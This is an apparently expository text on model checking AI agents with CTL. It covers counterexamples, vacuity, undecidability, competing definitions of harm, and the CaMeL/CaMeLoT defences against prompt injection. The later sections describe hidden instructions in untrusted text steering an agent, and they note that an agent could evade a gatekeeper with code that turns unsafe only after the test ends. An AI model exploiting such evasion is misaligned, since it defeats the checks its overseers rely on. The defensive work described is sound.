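To check AG ¬harm, the checker computes the set of states where EF harm holds and records the round in which it adds each state. It adds Confused first, then Hint, then Start. Beginning at Start and always moving to a state added one round earlier gives the shortest path to harm.

A counterexample to AF able must be an infinite path, but the checker can describe it with finitely many states by giving a beginning and a loop that repeats forever. A model usually contains several such loops, and the one the checker returns may not be the most informative. If fairness constraints apply, the loop must satisfy all of them. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove that finding the shortest such counterexample is NP-complete, so no known method finds one quickly for every model. Their algorithm instead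 returns a counterexample that tends to be short.

A counterexample doesn't show whether the fault lies in the agent, the model or the formula. Chechik and Gurfinkel (2005), in *A Framework for Counterexample Generation and Exploration*, write that the formula is usually wrong when verification begins, and they illustrate this with a lift. The requirement is that, from every state, all paths lead to the third floor with the doors open. In the first counterexample, the lift stays on the first floor forever. An engineer might conclude that the first floor is special and exclude it, but would then get a second counterexample in which the lift stays on the second floor. Seeing these paths together would have made it clear that the lift goes to the third floor only when somebody calls it. The requirement should have been that every call from the third floor eventually brings the lift there.

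The tutoring model has the same problem. If a developer removes one of its two loops, the model checker returns the other as the next counterexample. Some systems for language-model agents use counterexamples to repair plans automatically, and they can also end up fixing one error at a time.

Some formulas need a counterexample with more than one path, even when they contain only A operators. For example, AF AG able is false for the earlier learner who can forget the material once and then relearns it for good. The path that refutes the formula looks like a success, because on it the learner becomes able and never forgets. To see the failure, the developer also needs the side branch on which the learner forgets. *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) shows that counterexamples to CTL formulas of this kind are in general trees.

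A failed AG EF formula is even harder to illustrate. In the Quit variant, the checker can print the path Start, Hint, Confused, Quit, which shows that the learner may end up in Quit but not that there is no way back. *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) sets out what evidence each operator requires. Refuting EF takes an account of every path from the state. A developer who sees only the printed path may mistake it for an ordinary report of harm and try to prevent the harm instead of adding the missing repair.

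A set of states can serve as the evidence instead. It shows that harm is irreparable at Quit if it contains Quit, contains only harmful states and has no step leading out of it. In the Quit variant, the set contains only Quit. In a larger model, it may contain thousands of states, too many for a person to read through, though a program can check the three conditions quickly. *Rich Counter-Examples*, a 2012 paper, describes an extension of NuSMV, the predecessor of nuXmv, that exports branching counterexamples, but it also warns that their size can grow exponentially when a formula nests many operators. It is often more practical to look at the last state on the printed path and ask which repair should have been available there.

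### When the answer is "true"

A true AG formula normally comes without an example, so it is easy to accept without asking why it is true. Suppose an agent can make bank transfers, and the developer requires approval for each one:

```
AG (transfer ⇒ approved)
```

If no reachable state has the label "transfer", the formula is true because there is nothing to test. The developer may have forgotten the step that makes a transfer or put the label on a state that the system can't reach. The result would be the same even if approval were completely broken. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives a similar example, AG (req ⇒ AF ack), "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", which is true of any system that never produces a request. A formula that is true for this reason is called vacuously true. An older name for the problem is antecedent failure, because the "if"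 part is never true.

Under the general definition, which *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits to Kupferman and Vardi, a formula is vacuously true if it is true and some part of it has no effect on the outcome. In the example, that part is "approved". The developer can test this by replacing "approved" with "false", which gives AG (transfer ⇒ false), equivalent to AG ¬transfer. If this is true, then AG (transfer ⇒ φ) is true for every φ, including "not approved". The developer can therefore detect this kind of vacuity by checking whether EF transfer is false.

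*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) automates the same idea in a logic for continuous signals. For each "if … then" in a requirement, it generates a new formula asserting that the "if" part never happens. Many commercial model checkers routinely check for vacuity. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to help write security requirements for chips, cites the theoretical complexity of these checks. Testing every part of a formula takes roughly one ordinary check per part, but becomes much harder when the same part occurs several times.

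The requirement on repair needs this test too. If hints never confused anyone, AG EF ¬harm would be true only because no harm ever occurs, and the model would contain no information about repair. EF harm would be false in that case, but it is true in the original tutoring model, so the result there depends on the step from Confused to Start. A vacuous result can still be reassuring, since an agent that can't make transfers makes no unapproved ones. But the developer should then report that the agent can't make transfers, rather than that its approval procedure works.

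EF transfer can also be true when the model includes one kind of transfer but omits another, such as a scheduled payment. To see an example of a transfer the model allows, the developer can check AG ¬transfer, which should be false. If a transfer is possible, the check fails and the counterexample is a path that leads to one. Likewise, checking AG ¬able on the tutoring model returns Start, Hint, Able, the shortest way for the learner to succeed.

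As another precaution, the developer can break the model on purpose and see whether the answer changes. For example, adding a step that makes a transfer without approval should make AG (transfer ⇒ approved) false. If it is still true, something is wrong with the formula, the labels or the new step. In the tutor model, adding a step from Confused to Quit should make AG EF ¬harm false. If it stays true, the developer may have forgotten to label Quit "harm". In the redesigned tutor, restoring the step from Start to Answer should make AF able false. Each experiment tests only for a mistake that somebody thought of, so it is worth running several, one at a time.

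These habits are less common outside model checking. *Bounded Loops* is about agent harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and decides when its work is finished. A harness's requirements are typically hand-written gates, such as a command or test suite that must succeed, and no tool checks these gates for vacuity. For example, a gate that requires every test to pass will accept a run with no tests.

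### Why the method stops at finite models

For a finite model and a CTL formula, the algorithm always ends with the right answer, given enough time and memory. No such algorithm exists for programs in general. Many agents write and run programs, so it matters whether a developer is checking a finite model or an arbitrary program.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies this limit to AI agents. In the paper, an AI assistant submits a program and a gatekeeper has to decide whether to allow it. The gatekeeper may read the code and run it for as long as he likes. He has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every entry must come with a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The main theorem is that, for each of three requirements, no such pair of rulebooks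 can classify all programs correctly.

| Requirement | Can certificates cover every violating program? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Its published output does not depend on a secret bit | no | no |
| It eventually answers, whatever the input | no | no |

The theorem assumes that the programs are deterministic and come from a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. It also assumes that the certificates are finite and checkable. Without that condition, the gatekeeper could write "all programs that never perform the forbidden operation", which is an exact rule but gives no way to apply it.

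The argument for the first requirement uses Turing's halting problem. For any computation, one can write a program that silently runs it and performs the forbidden operation if it ever finishes. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. If every safe program had a certificate, we could therefore confirm that any endless computation is endless, which Turing's result rules out. But a violation always has a certificate, which is the number of steps after which it happens.

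Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. They know of no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so every feasible test run will look safe.

The requirement to answer is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. You can confirm the answer to one input by waiting for it, but no finite record covers all the inputs. As with any liveness property, no finite run can show a violation either.

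None of this affects CTL checking on a finite model, because the assumption of unlimited memory is false there. Pérez-Acle says so and uses graph algorithms to classify complete finite models exactly. Of the 2,744 deterministic models with three states, for example, 1,850 satisfy the first requirement and 894 violate it. Exact classification is possible because a program with m bits of memory, including its position in the code, has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it hasn't performed the forbidden operation within 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever.

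Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit of T steps makes all three requirements decidable, but that a checker that is always right must take close to T steps on some programs. The proof constructs a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives before the time limit is wrong. The bound assumes that programs can run other programs efficiently. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a symbolic checker has to be slow on an ordinary model with 30 or 60 variables.

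Such worst cases seem to be rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed up to 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none among the programs whose behaviour he could determine. These figures give little reassurance if the agent is trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it can choose a program that becomes unsafe only after the test ends. Random programs are also a poor guide to what a language model writes.

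A developer whose agent writes its own programs therefore can't expect an exact finite model of everything those programs might do. The usual solution is to model the environment in which they run. If a sandbox blocks every transfer without approval, the model can allow a generated program to attempt anything, and the proof of AG (transfer ⇒ approved) depends only on the sandbox. The developer can also accept only programs that can be proved safe, as the Linux kernel does with eBPF programs, small extensions that a verifier checks before the kernel loads them.

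Such a policy also rejects safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest version, which accepts a finite model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it, including in states the system never reaches. This version accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

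## Deciding which states count as harm

A model checker does not use the meaning of the word "harm". If the developer replaces the word with "q" throughout the nuXmv file, including in the label's definition, every verdict and counterexample stays the same.

Whether a requirement holds depends on which states are labelled "harm". The tutoring model has five states, so there are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign the label, and a checker accepts any of them as input. AG ¬harm is true at Start only if no state carries the label, because all five are reachable. AG EF ¬harm is true for the 16 assignments that leave Able unlabelled, including the one that labels the other four states as harm.

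Even in this small model, people can reasonably disagree about which states to label as harm. So far only Confused has counted. But the Turkish trial gave some reason to think that doing exercises for learners sets them back, so another developer might label Answer instead, or label both.

| States labelled "harm" | Can the tutor avoid harm whatever the learner does? |
|---|---|
| Confused | yes, by doing every exercise itself |
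| Answer | yes, by giving only hints |
| Confused and Answer | no, because any hint may confuse the learner |

A tutor that does every exercise provably satisfies AG ¬harm under the first row's labelling but violates it at its first step under the other two.

### Harm that occurs and harm that the agent causes

AG ¬harm requires that harm never occur, including harm the agent doesn't cause. Suppose the developer adds classmates to the model who can mock the learner at any time. If a state where this happens counts as harm, AG ¬harm is false for every possible tutor, even one that never causes harm itself.

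*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes an AI assistant whose objective doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100 that varies widely. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return the $80, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have earned. Although the trade can only help her, an assistant that penalises variation in the return never chooses it, and if the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment.

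Separating the two requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Another example from Richens and colleagues shows that CTL formulas can't express this comparison. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. A gentle drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both drugs therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. But half of the people killed by the risky drug would have recovered without it, so it harms 10 per cent of patients in this sense, while the gentle drug harms none.

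The transition system is the same for both drugs:

```
Patient ── Treated ──── Recovered ── Recovered ── …
   │           └─────── Dead ── Dead ── …
   └────── Untreated ── Recovered ── Recovered ── …
               └─────── Dead ── Dead ── …
```

Since the two models are identical, every CTL formula has the same truth value in both. A formula for "the drug never harms a patient" would have to be true of the gentle drug and false of the risky one, so no such formula exists for these models. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because the corresponding branches also have the same probabilities.

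A CTL formula can mention both branches. For example, it can require that the patient may die if treated and may recover if untreated, but both drugs satisfy this formula. The tree doesn't record which of the patients who die after treatment would have recovered without it.

A developer can add that information by hand. Suppose the model has two kinds of patient, and the label "resilient" marks those who would recover without treatment. Then AG (resilient ∧ treated ⇒ AX ¬dead) is true for the gentle drug and false for the risky one. The formula expresses the right requirement, but only because somebody worked out the causal question beforehand and wrote the result into the labels. That person can't look it up, since nobody observes the same patient both with and without the drug. Richens and colleagues point out that outcome statistics alone can't settle such questions, which also require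 a model of how actions produce outcomes.

Their own measure of harm compares the actual outcome with the outcome of a default action, such as giving no treatment. It counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, so benefits to some patients can't offset harm to others. In a model of the drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced harm by this measure by 90 per cent, while reducing the effect on symptoms by only 2 per cent.

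Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, if an objective depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, then some change in how outcomes arise will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful, even if the agent retrains. The theorem is about objectives that an agent maximises rather than formulas that a checker verifies, but a label that records only outcomes leaves out the same information as those objectives do.

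### A causal definition of harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, and a developer could use their definition to decide which states to label. It relies on causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable's value from the others. One works out what would have happened under a different action by replacing that action's equation with the alternative value and recalculating the other variables, an operation that has no counterpart in CTL.

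The definition also needs a utility u(o) between 0 and 1 for each outcome o, and a default utility d, which represents how well off the person should be by ordinary standards. Suppose an agent did x, with outcome o. The action x harms the person if there is an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that:

- **H1:** u(o) < d, so the person ends up worse off than the default;
- **H2:** doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′).

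"Caused" in H2 means that three conditions hold. First, x and o both actually happened. Second, replacing x with x′ would change the outcome to o′ while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept their actual values. Third, if x consists of several parts, no smaller selection of them would be enough.

The clause about keeping other variables fixed deals with backup causes. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so a simple comparison with "no bombing" shows no harm. But the rebels didn't actually kill anyone. If we keep that fact fixed and remove the bombing, the refugees survive, so the bombing caused their deaths.

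A third condition separates harm from strict harm. Let o″ be the outcome if x′ replaces x and nothing else is kept fixed.

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), so the alternative would not have made things even worse.

Beckers and colleagues apply all three conditions to a self-driving car. It detects a stationary car ahead, too late for its driver, Bob, to take over in the ten seconds that the system allows him. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. The equations are:

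```
steer      = obstacle
hit_fence  = steer
hit_car    = obstacle and not hit_fence
outcome    = 1    if the car hits nothing
             0.5  if it hits the fence
             0    if it hits the stationary car
```

Each outcome's number is its utility, and the default is 1, meaning Bob is uninjured. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we keep hit_car at its actual value, false, and suppose the car hadn't steered. It would then have hit nothing, with outcome 1, so steering caused the injury and H2 holds too. The car therefore harmed Bob. H3 fails because, with nothing kept fixed, not steering leads to the collision and outcome 0. The harm therefore wasn't strict, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

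Bob disagrees, saying that he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If the model includes "alert Bob" as a third option and Bob is right about his driving, H3 holds for that alternative and the car strictly harmed him. If instead the default is 0.5, on the grounds that nobody can expect to escape an emergency uninjured, H1 fails and there was no harm. The same crash can therefore count as strict harm, harm or no harm, depending on the listed options and the default.

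Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it lets them distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the default includes a tip, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) keeps the default as a parameter. It measures harm by taking the lower of the default and the alternative's utility, then subtracting the utility of what actually happened. For Bob, with a default of 1, the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

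The default also determines whether Answer should be labelled as harm. Suppose a learner has utility 0.5 after the tutor does the exercise for them, an able learner has utility 1, and this learner would have become able after a hint. If the default is 0.5, the tutor only failed to benefit the learner, but if it is 1, because a tutor owes its learners some progress, doing the exercise was harm. The definition shows that the two developers disagree about the default, but they still have to agree on its value.

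Each group has objected to the other's definition. Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and takes too much computation except in small models. It can't handle their drug doses, for instance, because a dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues concede that the general problem is intractable but expect the relevant models to be small. They object to the other definition's use of a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default action, that definition finds no harm, because the doctor did nothing different from the default. This is a serious problem for labeling an agent's states, because harm done by an agent that follows its approved procedure would never get a label.

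*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) continues to use these definitions. It defines the expected harm of an AI's decision relative to the AI's own model of the world. An AI with a wrong model could therefore count a harmful decision as harmless, so a developer who uses such a measure has to check whose model it relies on.

A causal definition of harm can't be used directly as a CTL label, because it classifies an action in a particular situation, while a label applies to a state however the system reached it. One learner may be confused because the tutor gave her a bad hint, and another because she came to the lesson exhausted. If the model puts both in the state Confused, the label "harm caused by the tutor" is wrong for the second learner. The developer has to split Confused into separate states for the two causes.

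### Asimov's First Law as a formula

Tait, whose example of vague "harm" was a robot that never acts for fear of annoying someone, proposes a different remedy. Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Tait replaces "harm" with a quantity, the expected damage d(a, h) that action a does to person h:

```
d(a, h) = E [ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) · r(t) dt ]
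```

Here r(t) is the rate at which the action damages the person at time t, physically or psychologically. The integral adds up the damage from now until a horizon T. The factor e^(−λt) gives later damage less weight, and a higher discount rate λ makes the weight fall faster. E is the average over all the ways the world might develop, weighted by how likely each is given the agent's evidence.

In Tait's verbal statement of the law, an action is acceptable if d(a, h) stays below a threshold X for every person who hasn't given valid consent. The threshold applies to each person separately, so a low average can't offset a large harm to one person. Doing nothing counts as an action. If no action keeps everyone below the threshold, the agent has to minimise the damage. In the formal version, it compares actions first by the worst damage to any individual, then by the total damage.

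An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on T and λ. One tutor does every exercise for the learner, which causes no damage for the first ten weeks. The learner then has to work without help, and the damage is one unit a week. Another tutor gives hints, which confuse the learner and cause one unit of damage a week for the first two weeks and none afterwards. The threshold X is 5 units. If both tutors are below it, the one with less total damage is chosen under the formal rule.

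| Horizon T | Discount rate λ, per week | Damage from doing exercises | Damage from hints | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.02 | 0 | 1.96 | do the exercises |
| 52 weeks | 0.02 | 23.3 | 1.96 | give hints |
| 52 weeks | 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.65 | do the exercises |

Doing the exercises appears harmless over a horizon of eight weeks, but over a year the harm is more than four times the threshold and the rule forbids them. A higher discount rate makes them permissible again, although nothing about the tutors or the learner has changed. Tait's horizon moves forward as time passes, so it eventually includes the later damage, but by then the damage may be too late to prevent.

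In three footnotes, Tait leaves the threshold X, the horizon T and the order of priorities in emergencies to the relevant legal authorities, and considers it an advantage that different jurisdictions will choose differently. This has some merit, because legislatures have more right than a developer to decide how much risk people must accept, and once they have fixed the numbers, an auditor can calculate whether an action complies. Until then, the formula is exact but doesn't determine which states count as harm, so a developer who labels a state "harm" when d(a, h) ≥ X has to choose X, T and λ.

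An exact formula can also differ from what its author meant. The first step of Tait's printed rule allows any action to which at least one person has consented. Tait mentions killing a patient for organs as something the law should prevent. But if a medical robot would kill one patient to give her organs to another, and the recipient consents to the transplant, the printed rule permits it however much damage it does to the woman who dies. The verbal version of the law forbids it, because it requires consent from each person who would suffer damage above the threshold.

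The rule for emergencies has a similar mistake. In Tait's example, two cars are sinking into a river and a robot can rescue the people in only one of them. Under the verbal version, the robot must minimise the damage, which means rescuing somebody. The formula, however, covers only actions that push every person above the threshold. Rescuing either car would keep its occupants below it, so both rescues are excluded and the robot can only do nothing. If there is also a bystander on the bank who is in no danger whatever the robot does, no action is left and the rule gives no answer. Both mistakes are easy to correct, but a checker given the printed rule would have enforced it as written. They were found only because the formula was precise enough to work through by hand.

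### When the predicate decides the verdict

Labels cause the same trouble when people apply logic to real data. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya T.V. and Rao (2025) assess COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and a system that predicts whether to approve a loan. Deontic logic adds the operators O, "it is obligatory that", and P, "it is permitted that". They resemble CTL's A and E, because O φ is true if φ holds in every acceptable alternative to the present world, and P φ is true if φ holds in at least one. Priya T.V. and Rao combine these operators with linear temporal logic because they expect an AI system's obligations to unfold along a single course of events.

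The researchers wrote five ethical requirements for each system and checked them against datasets of recorded decisions using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. COMPAS failed three of its requirements and the loan system failed two, so the researchers classified both as unethical. To connect the formulas to the data, they had to define when each predicate is true of a person.

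| System | Predicate in words | True of a person in the data when |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | the system considers sensitive attributes | the person's race is African-American |
| COMPAS | the system performs an assessment | the person reoffended |
| Loans | the system considers sensitive attributes | the person is a woman |
| Loans | the system permits an appeal | the application was rejected |

Under these definitions, the loan system counts as "considering sensitive attributes" for every woman who applies, even if it never receives the applicant's gender, but not for any man, even if it rejects him because he is a man. The requirement that rejected applicants can appeal passes automatically, even for a lender with no appeals procedure, because "permits an appeal" is true of exactly the rejected applicants.

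The formulas add a further difficulty. Priya T.V. and Rao express "it is forbidden to base decisions on sensitive attributes" as ¬P (sensitive ⇒ approved), for every applicant. The paper defines a forbidden statement as one that is false in every acceptable world. The implication "sensitive ⇒ approved" is false only when the applicant is a woman and the system rejects her, so the formula requires every applicant to be a woman whom the system rejects. The loan system violates this requirement, but that is not evidence that it discriminates, and neither is the corresponding result for COMPAS. Either system may well be unfair for other reasons.

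One of the loan requirements has more substance. It requires that similar applicants get the same decision, where applicants are similar if their credit scores and incomes differ by no more than certain tolerances. The system failed, so at least two applicants whom the researchers regarded as similar got different decisions. Even here, the result depends on the tolerances someone chose. Wider tolerances make the requirement harder to meet because more pairs of applicants count as similar, while tolerances of zero would limit it to applicants with identical scores and incomes.

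A better predicate for "considers race" would be true if changing only the defendant's race changes the system's output. The paper defines such a notion, counterfactual fairness, but checking it requires running the system on altered cases, and a table of past decisions can't replace that. Priya T.V. and Rao acknowledge that they checked recorded decisions rather than the workings of the models, and say that their results illustrate a method and aren't claims about the deployed systems.

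A developer can easily catch labels like these before proving anything. The developer imagines a system that obviously lacks the property, such as a lender who ignores all complaints, and checks whether the label would still be true of it. If it would, the label measures something else.

### Can a specification of harm ever be complete?

Each of these definitions leaves something open, whether it is a default, a horizon or a tolerance. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this is unavoidable, because no specification can capture harm completely. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, states the claim as a theorem of information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I the information in a system's specification. The theorem is:

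```
I(O; I) < H(O)
```

The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the correct classification is before anyone consults the specification. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. It can never exceed H(O), and the two are equal exactly when the specification determines the correct classification in every case. According to the theorem, they are never equal if harm is defined outside the system.

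The proof sketch starts from the premise that O is external to the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks. Equality would mean that the specification determines O completely, which contradicts this.

The argument relies almost entirely on the step from "external" to "contains information that the specification lacks", which isn't valid in general. Suppose a school board decides which states of the tutoring model are harmful and publishes its list, which contains only Confused. The developer copies the list into the specification. The board defined harm outside the system, yet the specification determines whether each state is harmful. If all five states are equally likely, H(O) and I(O; I) are both 0.72 bits. Young's comparison of a specification to a map that can't contain everything about its territory fails here, because a map of five states can contain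 everything about them.

The board's list could be rejected on the grounds that real harm always includes something no list mentions. That may be true, but it is then a premise, which the theorem only restates in the language of information theory. The paper also argues that if the concept of harm is ambiguous, H(O) is greater than zero, so the specification must fall short. This argument has the same gap, because equality can hold when H(O) is positive, as it does for the board's list.

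Young also proposes to test the theory by measurement. If people's labels for 1,000 medical emergencies have an entropy of 0.8 bits and the system's predictions account for 0.4 bits, the gap is 0.4 bits. That would show that this specification is incomplete, but not that every other one must be. The entropy here measures disagreement between people, and it is 0.8 bits when about a quarter of them answer a yes-or-no question differently from the rest. If people disagree that much, there may be no single true classification for a specification to capture.

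The paper's informal reasons for the premise are more persuasive than the theorem. Whether chemotherapy is harmful depends on the patient's situation. Some harms, such as an algorithm's bias, come to light only after years of use. People also add new categories of harm over time, so a robot that follows every rule may cause emotional harm that its rules don't cover. And some cases have no agreed answer. If doctors can treat either one severely injured patient or five with moderate injuries, minimising the worst individual harm and minimising the total harm may lead to different decisions. These are good reasons to expect that any list of harmful states for a widely used agent will be incomplete.

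*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, a lower bound on how much information a specified reward must contain about the true reward for an agent that maximises it to be safe. The bound depends on how reliably a well-informed agent could bring about each outcome, and the paper concludes that a safe reward needs a great deal of information. This result has a weaker requirement, since the agent only has to perform acceptably and the specification doesn't have to be complete. But the proof needs an extra assumption, that the true values of different outcomes are statistically independent. In practice, similar outcomes often have similar values, and a specification that exploits this might need less information.

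Young's theorem leaves partial specifications untouched, even if one accepts its premise. Suppose the developer forbids an agent to delete any file that has no backup:

```
AG ¬(delete ∧ ¬backup)
```

The specification defines what is forbidden, and the computer's records show whether a file has a backup, so "harm" needs no further definition. Young accepts that a counterexample can refute a single rule, and denies only that anyone can test a whole system of rules this way without a complete account of harm.

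A partial specification permits every harm it doesn't list. When people discover a new harm, the developer can add a formula for it, and the earlier proofs remain valid as long as the model stays the same. If the harm involves something the model leaves out, such as the learner's morale, the developer has to extend the model and rerun all the checks.

Young recommends that systems recognise their own uncertainty and act cautiously when it is high. A CTL label has no value for "unsure", but the developer can add a separate label, "unclear", for states that people couldn't classify or didn't agree on. The formula AG (unclear ⇒ AX ask) requires the agent to consult a person in the next step whenever it reaches such a state. This covers only the states that somebody recognised as unclear in advance.

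## Checking a language-model agent's plan before it runs

Some labels need no judgement about harm. A reader can tell from a plan's text whether it calls the tool that deletes a file, and whether it calls the backup tool first. *CaMeLoT*, published in September 2026, describes a system that relies on such labels. A language model writes a plan as a short program, CaMeLoT turns the program into a transition system, and nuXmv checks that system against CTL formulas before the agent calls any tool.

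### Why there is a plan to check

Many language-model agents choose each action only after seeing the result of the previous one, so they never have a complete plan. CaMeLoT avoids this by extending CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model first writes the whole plan in a restricted form of Python.

CaMeL defends against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other text the agent will read. It uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request and writes the program. The reader extracts information, such as an email address, from untrusted text but can't call tools. A hidden instruction can therefore make the reader return a false address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

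To limit the damage from false data, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short Python function checks these records and allows or refuses the call. This works well for stopping a payment to an account number from an untrusted email, but it is poorly suited to requirements about a whole run, such as "every incident ticket is eventually resolved", because the function checks one call at a time. If a plan contains a long investigation and then disconnects a computer without the necessary approval, CaMeL refuses only the last step, after the agent has run all the others. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before it runs and keeps CaMeL's own checks.

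### From three lines of Python to a counterexample

The paper's simplest example is a plan for sending Bob a message. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Find Bob's address in: " + messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The first line fetches the messages in a chat channel, the second has the reader find Bob's address in them, and the third sends the message. CaMeLoT processes the plan in four steps:

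1. It parses the program and divides it into tool calls, assignments, conditionals and loops.
2. It turns each part into one or more states. A conditional gets a step for each branch, and a loop gets one step for another round and one for leaving. The model omits the conditions themselves, so either step is always possible.
3. It labels the states with the tools that the plan calls there and with the origin of the data that each call uses.
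4. It selects the policies that concern these tools and has nuXmv check them.

The message plan has no branches, so its five states form a single line:

```
Init ── Read ── Extract ── Send ── Done
```

For the third step, CaMeLoT sorts values into four classes, from most to least trustworthy: text that the planner wrote into the program, data from the user, data from untrusted tools, and anything the reader produced. A value computed from several others gets the least trustworthy of their classes. Bob's address comes from the reader, so it belongs to the least trustworthy class, and the state Send gets the labels "call_send_direct_message" and "recipient_tainted".

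One of the policies forbids direct messages to recipients from untrusted sources:

```
AG (call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)
```

The formula is false at Init because the only path leads to Send, where the call happens and the recipient isn't trusted. nuXmv returns this path as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the violated policy and the steps that led to the violation in plain language, sends this description to the planner, and asks for a new plan. It then checks the new plan, repeating the process until a plan passes or it reaches the attempt limit. Here, a new plan could pass if it took Bob's address from the user's request instead of the channel.

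The policy would have blocked the message even if the address in the channel was Bob's real one, because the address isn't available to CaMeLoT before the plan runs. For the same reason, CaMeLoT treats a value as tainted whenever the value's trustworthiness depends on facts that are available only later. The description of a calendar event, for example, is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but the plan doesn't show who did. Some safe plans therefore fail the check, and the planner usually has to try once more.

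### The policy templates

Most of the paper's temporal policies concern an invented security operations centre, where an agent handles alerts about possible break-ins. The agent can investigate an alert, open a ticket, request approval from the incident-response team, and isolate a computer from the network.

CaMeLoT uses two propositions for each tool. "call_a" is true only in a state where the plan calls tool a, while "a_called" stays true from that state on. The second lets a formula refer to the past, for which CTL has no operators. The main templates are:

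| Template | What it requires of the plan |
|---|---|
| AG (call_b ⇒ a_called) | b never comes before the first a |
| A[¬call_b U a_called] | every run calls a, and b never comes before it |
| AF call_a | every run calls a |
| AG (call_a ⇒ AF call_b) | after a, every run goes on to call b |
| AG (call_a ⇒ AX ¬call_b) | b is never the next step after a |
| EF call_a | at least one possible run calls a |
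| AG (call_a ⇒ EF call_b) | after a, it remains possible to call b |

The first two templates are easy to confuse. The rule that the agent must confirm which computer is affected before isolating it is written with the second template, A[¬call_isolate_host U confirm_host_called]. A plan that neither confirms nor isolates anything fails this formula, even though such a plan can't isolate the wrong computer. The first template is the right one if the developer only wants to forbid isolation without confirmation.

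AF and EF differ when the plan has branches. Suppose the user asks the agent to look through recent bank transactions and change the password if anything is suspicious. A correct plan contains an "if" with a branch that doesn't change the password, so AF call_update_password is false for that plan and EF call_update_password is true. For this request, CaMeLoT produced the last template in the table, with the transaction check as a and the password change as b.

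### How it compared with checks at run time

The researchers first measured how much of CaMeL's protection a check before the run can reproduce. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on Slack, banking, travel and office tasks. CaMeL has 28 policies for AgentDojo's tools that change something, and the researchers could express 22 of them fully in CTL. The other six depend on facts that don't exist before the run. CaMeLoT also doesn't model who may read a document, so it may accept a plan that sends private data to the wrong person. CaMeL would then have to stop the plan at run time.

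The researchers ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model. They allowed repair only for plans that used Python operations CaMeLoT doesn't support.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems allow the plan, and it does what the user wanted | 42 |
| Both systems block the plan | 17 |
| Both systems allow the plan, but it doesn't do what the user wanted | 22 |
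| The plan succeeds only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The plan succeeds only under CaMeL | 7 |

The paper reports agreement in 59 of 75 cases, where 59 is the sum of the first two rows and 75 is the total without the third. It attributes most of the disagreements to CaMeL blocking plans because of facts known only at run time. That doesn't explain the last row, where CaMeL's result was better. Six of those seven tasks came from the office setting, where CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's trust labels for 13 of the 14 functions that return data. CaMeLoT treats uncertain data as tainted, which is a plausible cause of these disagreements.

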